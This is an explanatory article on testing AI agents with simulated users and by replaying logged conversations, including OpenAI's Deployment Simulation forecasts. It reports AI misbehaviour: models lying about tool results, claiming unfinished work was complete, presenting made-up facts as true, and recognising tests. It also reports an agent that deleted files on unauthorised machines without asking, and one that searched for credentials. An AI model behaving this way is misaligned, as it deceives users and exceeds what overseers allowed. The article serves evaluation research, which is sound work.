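A simulated user can expose a fault even if it doesn't behave like a typical customer. If a simulated customer clearly asks the agent to cancel the kettle and it cancels the lamp, the shop has found a real error. Before blaming the agent for a failure, though, an engineer should check that the simulated user kept to its goal. When Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users, they blamed the simulated user for 40% of the failures and the agent for 49%. In 45 failed conversations with people, they blamed the user for 62%, often because of a misunderstanding or an instruction the participant had only partly followed. Simulated users will therefore miss many of the failures that begin with a confused customer, so a simulated test with no failures is weak evidence that the agent is safe to release.

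Comparing two versions is also more defensible than predicting how well either will do. If a simulator's bias is the simulated success rate minus the real one, then

simulated difference = real difference + (bias for the new version − bias for the old version)

A simulator that adds 14 points to both versions' scores still gives the right difference between them. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found that errors partly cancel like this when models simulate survey respondents. Six models predicted how people in 12 countries had answered 60 questions. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it disappeared when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Other errors remained, and the average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 points. Because models share errors, several simulators can also agree and all be wrong.

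The bias will not cancel out if the new version behaves differently towards users than the old one. Suppose the new version asks three questions before it cancels an order. A simulated customer will probably answer all three patiently, while some real customers will leave after the first. The simulated tests would then favour the new version because of questions that drive some real customers away.

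Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses simulation to decide which versions of its card-support agent to test in live trials. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) reports that scores from simulated and real conversations were highly correlated across four versions. With so few versions, even a random ranking would be in the right order one time in 24. The bank then tested open-weight models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and ran a live trial of the one it chose. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

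This is good evidence that simulation can find a better version, but the rejected candidates never reached customers, so nobody knows whether one of them would have done even better. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator.

### Forecasting a success rate

To forecast an agent's success rate with customers, a developer has to know the simulator's bias, which requires some conversations with real people. Zerhoudi tested a correction on the survey answers by measuring the bias in seven countries and subtracting it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, which is still large.

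Using a smaller test with people to correct an agent's simulated-user results may not be worthwhile. Suppose the agent succeeds on 78% of 1,000 tasks with a simulated user, and the developer has people take the user's place in 100 of the same tasks. The agent succeeds on 64 of these with people and on 77 with the simulated user. The simulation appears to overstate success by 13 percentage points, so the corrected forecast is 65%, which is close to the 64% measured with people alone.

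This forecast is more precise when the agent fails on the same tasks with both kinds of user. Suppose it succeeds with both on 52 tasks, fails with both on 11, and gets different results on the other 37. The corrected forecast then has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The 100 conversations with people alone give an estimate of 64% with a margin of about nine points, so adding the simulated conversations in this way makes the forecast less precise.

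In practice, simulated users can match real ones this poorly. Kantharuban and Mueller scored how closely the outcomes of simulated conversations matched the outcomes real people got on the same tasks. The best score was 0.62 out of 1, whereas unrelated outcomes with similar success rates would score about 0.5.

A developer without user traffic should therefore not present a simulated success rate as a forecast of success with real users. A developer who publishes the rate should name the model that played the user, since changing that model alone can move the result by nine points. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same. Those people should include the groups the agent will serve, because a simulator can be much less accurate for some groups than for others.

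## Can logged conversations be replayed to test a new version?

Once its agent is in use, the shop can replay logged conversations instead of inventing customers. The new version responds to a real customer's message, but the customer doesn't see the response. Replaying a random sample of conversations can also give a failure rate.

The main evidence on how well replay works comes from OpenAI, which published a method called Deployment Simulation in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used replays to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

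### The five steps

1. Sample the beginnings of conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Generate the next response. The candidate, meaning the model due for release, answers the message in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
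3. Search for new failures. An automated audit looks through the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Estimate rates. A grader with fixed instructions labels the responses for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. Check the forecast. After release, the same graders label the candidate's real conversations.

In the shop, one sampled message might be "cancel my order pls", after which the current version cancelled the wrong order. The new version gets the same conversation up to that message, and a grader checks whether it asks which order the customer means. Most of the sample would be ordinary requests that the current version handled well, so the replays also show whether the new version handles those worse.

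The last step is unusual. Developers rarely state before a release how often a failure will occur and then publish how wrong they were.

### How good were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or harmful handling of vulnerable users, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool returned.

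For nine of the content categories, Williams and colleagues could compare replay with a test OpenAI already used. That test uses deliberately difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Nine categories and three changes of model gave 27 cases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

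| Size of the real change | Cases | Replay correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Replay was clearly better at predicting large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. The difficult prompts gave six wrong predictions on large changes. Three of these concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response to any prompt, and the researchers counted the ties as errors. Excluding extremism, replay was right on nine of the ten large changes and the difficult prompts on seven.

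Replay can also forecast how often a behavior will occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

However, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model was about as accurate and took much less work. For GPT-5.4, replay scored better than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows six of the categories, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

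| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming that unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

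Williams and colleagues point out that replay predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×. But nobody knows before a release which categories those will be, so a developer can act only on the changes that replay forecasts. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the old rate by at least 1.5×, and only four of them were closer to the real rate than the old rate was.

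The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool but acts as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. If the shop forecast one wrong refund a week and was off by the same factor, it would get three a day.

The study has not shown that replay forecasts made before a release improve on the two simple alternatives, the old rates and the difficult prompts. OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, and they were not significantly better than either one. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. These were significantly better than the difficult prompts. After seeing the results, the researchers found two errors in the figures they were comparing replay with.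 Correcting them made replay look worse, and Williams and colleagues say that its remaining advantage over the difficult prompts should not count as confirmed. They deserve credit for publishing all three stages.

The evidence that replay can reveal new kinds of failure is a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in replays made before that release. But the researchers ran this audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that replay would reveal subtler or rarer failures. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, assuming the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

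### Changed requests or an unfaithful environment?

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new version different requests, or because the replay environment differs from the real service. After release, a developer can measure the two causes separately by replaying the new version on its own users' conversations:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in replays of the new conversations) × (rate in replays of the new conversations / real rate)

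The first factor compares two sets of requests in the same environment, and the second compares two environments with the same kind of requests. Suppose the shop forecast 20 failures per 100,000 requests, replays of the new conversations give 25, and the real rate is 100. The factors are 0.8 and 0.25, so the difference between environments caused most of the fivefold underestimate. The two causes can also work in opposite directions and partly cancel, which makes the forecasting method look more accurate than it is.

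For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replays with different software from what serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. The finding is encouraging for the method because a developer can fix its own software, but can't control what users will ask.

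A developer can also measure the environment's error before a release by replaying the current version on its own conversations and comparing the resulting failure rate with the real one. OpenAI now does this, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the median error for GPT-5.5 was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for dishonesty and similar behaviour. To predict changes, OpenAI compares replays of the new and old models, so that errors common to both cancel out, as they can with simulated users. The shop should do the same instead of comparing a replay of the new version with the old version's real rate.

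Changes in users' requests had a smaller but not negligible effect. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users were not the only source of variation. The finding is still a reason to sample from the most recent conversations, which the study did not do.

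### Can a model tell a replay from real use?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, and its score is then weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

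Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, replays and conventional tests, all with GPT-5.2, on three measures. A detector, also GPT-5.2, classified each conversation as real use or a test. Other graders checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. The table gives the results in percent. AIME is a mathematics competition.

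| Source | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replays | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Tests for secret disobedience | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| SWE-bench | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| AIME | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

The detector classified 98.9–100% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Realistic requests are therefore useful both because they contain users' mistakes and because they don't look like tests.

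That comparison was an easy test of replay, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. A new model normally continues conversations begun by an older one, whose habits it may not share. Replaying an agent's work also gives the model more chances to detect something odd. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when coding tasks were replayed, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time. The figure was 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic.

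These figures are hard to interpret because several models produced the original traffic, and some models may mention tests more readily than others. Reasoning about grading or monitoring, a broader measure, was almost equally common in real traffic and replays. But the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% is large enough that a developer should measure recognition again for each new model. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and a grader that reads the reasoning will not detect this.

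### How to replay an agent that uses tools

Replaying a chatbot conversation requires only text, but an agent's next response may include dozens of tool calls whose results depend on things outside the conversation. Suppose the shop replays "cancel my order pls" a month later. The new version may cancel somebody's order if it works on the live database, and it can't do the task if it gets no tool results.

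OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the tools. When the candidate calls a tool, this simulator writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 in Codex. They replayed these with GPT-5.5 and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- The original trace. If the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the simulator can return the same result, including a failure such as a lost connection.
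- The files as they stood at the time. The simulator can run a command on a copy of the code and return the real output.
- Past tool calls and their results from other conversations, which show what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to outside services, so that the simulator can look things up but change nothing.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a language model based on GPT-5.4 the start of a conversation, followed by its real and simulated continuations in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without the extra help, the model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

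This result applies to one discriminator, and a better judge may notice more differences. The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds, partly by testing it against that discriminator, which they also strengthened. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated run 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Realistic results can also be wrong. If the simulator invents a plausible shipping date for order 4471, the discriminator may accept it, but the agent's correct next action depends on the true date. The risk is greatest when the candidate does something the old model never did, because the original trace has no matching result, and developers most want to examine those runs. The shop can avoid part of this problem by running its ordinary order tools on a copy of the database and simulating only the services it can't copy, such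 as a courier's tracking page.

Comparing failure rates in replays with known rates is a stronger check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the margins of error. Replays also had some success in forecasting a later model's behaviour. They predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when its employees used the new model. In one real case, an employee had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted files on them.

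Replay can also compare two versions on the same tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The grader flagged 73 seriously unwanted actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, a fall of 53%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the fall was about 57%, so visible awareness doesn't explain the improvement. The replays also showed that Astra was worse in one way, as it searched for passwords and similar credentials more often than Sol.

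### What a log must hold to allow replay

OpenAI could use only coding runs whose conversation and file state it could recover. Operators who want to replay runs later therefore have to plan to keep more records than they might need to investigate a single failure. The table lists the records needed for this method.

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The full context up to the user's message, including earlier tool results | The new version has to start from the same point as the old one |
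| Which parts of the context were instructions and tool descriptions | The tester replaces these with the new version's own and leaves the rest unchanged |
| The time of the message | Words such as "yesterday" and deadlines depend on it |
| Files and databases as they stood at that time | The new version's lookups have to return what they would have returned then |
| Every tool call in the original response, with its result or error | A simulator can reuse the results |
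| Attachments | The request may make no sense without them |
| Whether the user allowed this use | The operator has to leave out the others |
| How the operator chose the sample, and what it excluded | The forecast applies only to similar traffic |
| Versions of the graders and the replay software | The check after release has to repeat the same measurement |

The state of the database is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the shop replays the request from the customer who asked to cancel her kettle but had her lamp cancelled instead. If the database still shows the lamp as cancelled, the new version finds only the kettle order open, so it cancels the kettle and passes without having to choose between the two. To restore the earlier state, the shop can keep a history of changes and undo those made after her message arrived, which avoids storing a full copy of the database for every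 request.

Removing personal details can also damage a replay. If a label replaces an order number in the log, the same label has to replace it in the database copy, or the new version will look for an order that doesn't exist. OpenAI's replays suggested that GPT-5.5 presented made-up facts as true more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that the software for removing identifying details caused false alarms (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

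The last row of the table is based on another problem OpenAI had. By the time it released GPT-5.6, its replay software had changed so much that it could no longer fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5. A forecast is much less useful if nobody can check it, so the operator should keep the old software running until it has checked its forecasts.

### Public conversations as a substitute

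A developer without suitable logs, or an outside auditor, can replay conversations from a public dataset such as WildChat, which contains a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models through the Hugging Face website, and users explicitly agreed to have their conversations published without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the resulting forecasts with the models' real rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The mean error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results are good for conversations that were two to three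 years old, but the forecasts are too inaccurate to choose between two versions that perform similarly.

WildChat is much less suitable for agents. In one sample, about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) singled out six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report forecast errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories. That number can't be a ratio of ordinary multiplicative errors, because the six make up most of a group of eight categories whose mean error was only 3.6×. But forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure, so the direction of the result is credible even if its size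 is unclear.

Outside auditors are further limited because they usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error for the group of eight rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings almost matched. This doesn't show that either ranking predicts real misbehaviour, since nobody checked the results for the other companies' models against those models' own traffic. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured models from the same company.

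WildChat would be a poor choice for the shop because its users weren't asking about orders and its conversations contain no order database. It could still reveal general faults, such as rudeness or invented facts.

### What replay cannot test

Replay finds only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI reports that its own experiments could detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and serious failures.

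Logged requests also come from people who knew what the old version could do. If the new version can change delivery addresses, customers will start asking it to, but the logs will contain few such requests. The four models in the study were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Each replay also stops after one response. If the new version asks "Which order do you mean?", a grader can judge the question, but the log has no customer reply to it. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. That may be true for dishonesty and harmful content, which a grader can usually see in a single response, but probably not for whether a customer gets her refund. The shop could continue the conversation with a simulated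 user, but it would have to treat the outcome as cautiously as any other simulated result.

The earlier part of the conversation causes a similar problem, because it contains the old version's replies. If the old version asked for an order number in its first reply, the new version receives the number whether or not it would have asked. Replays from a customer's first message avoid this, so the shop should report them separately from replays that begin later.

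The check after release can't catch a failure that the graders always miss. The same graders label the replays and the real conversations, so the failure will be absent from both sets of labels, and the forecast will look accurate. The shop should have people label a sample of the replays and a sample of the real conversations.

Consent limits the sample as well. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People who refuse permission may ask about more sensitive matters, and a forecast based on other users' conversations doesn't cover them. Where privacy law lets the shop reuse customers' messages for testing, the shop should say which customers its forecast leaves out.

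Finally, a small operator may have too few conversations to measure a low failure rate. If 1% of requests fail, 500 replays will contain five failures on average, but chance could produce anything from one to ten. The shop couldn't tell a version that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2%. Generating several responses to each request would show how consistent the new version is, but it wouldn't add new kinds of request. The shop would learn more by reading all 500 pairs of old and new responses than by calculating a failure rate.
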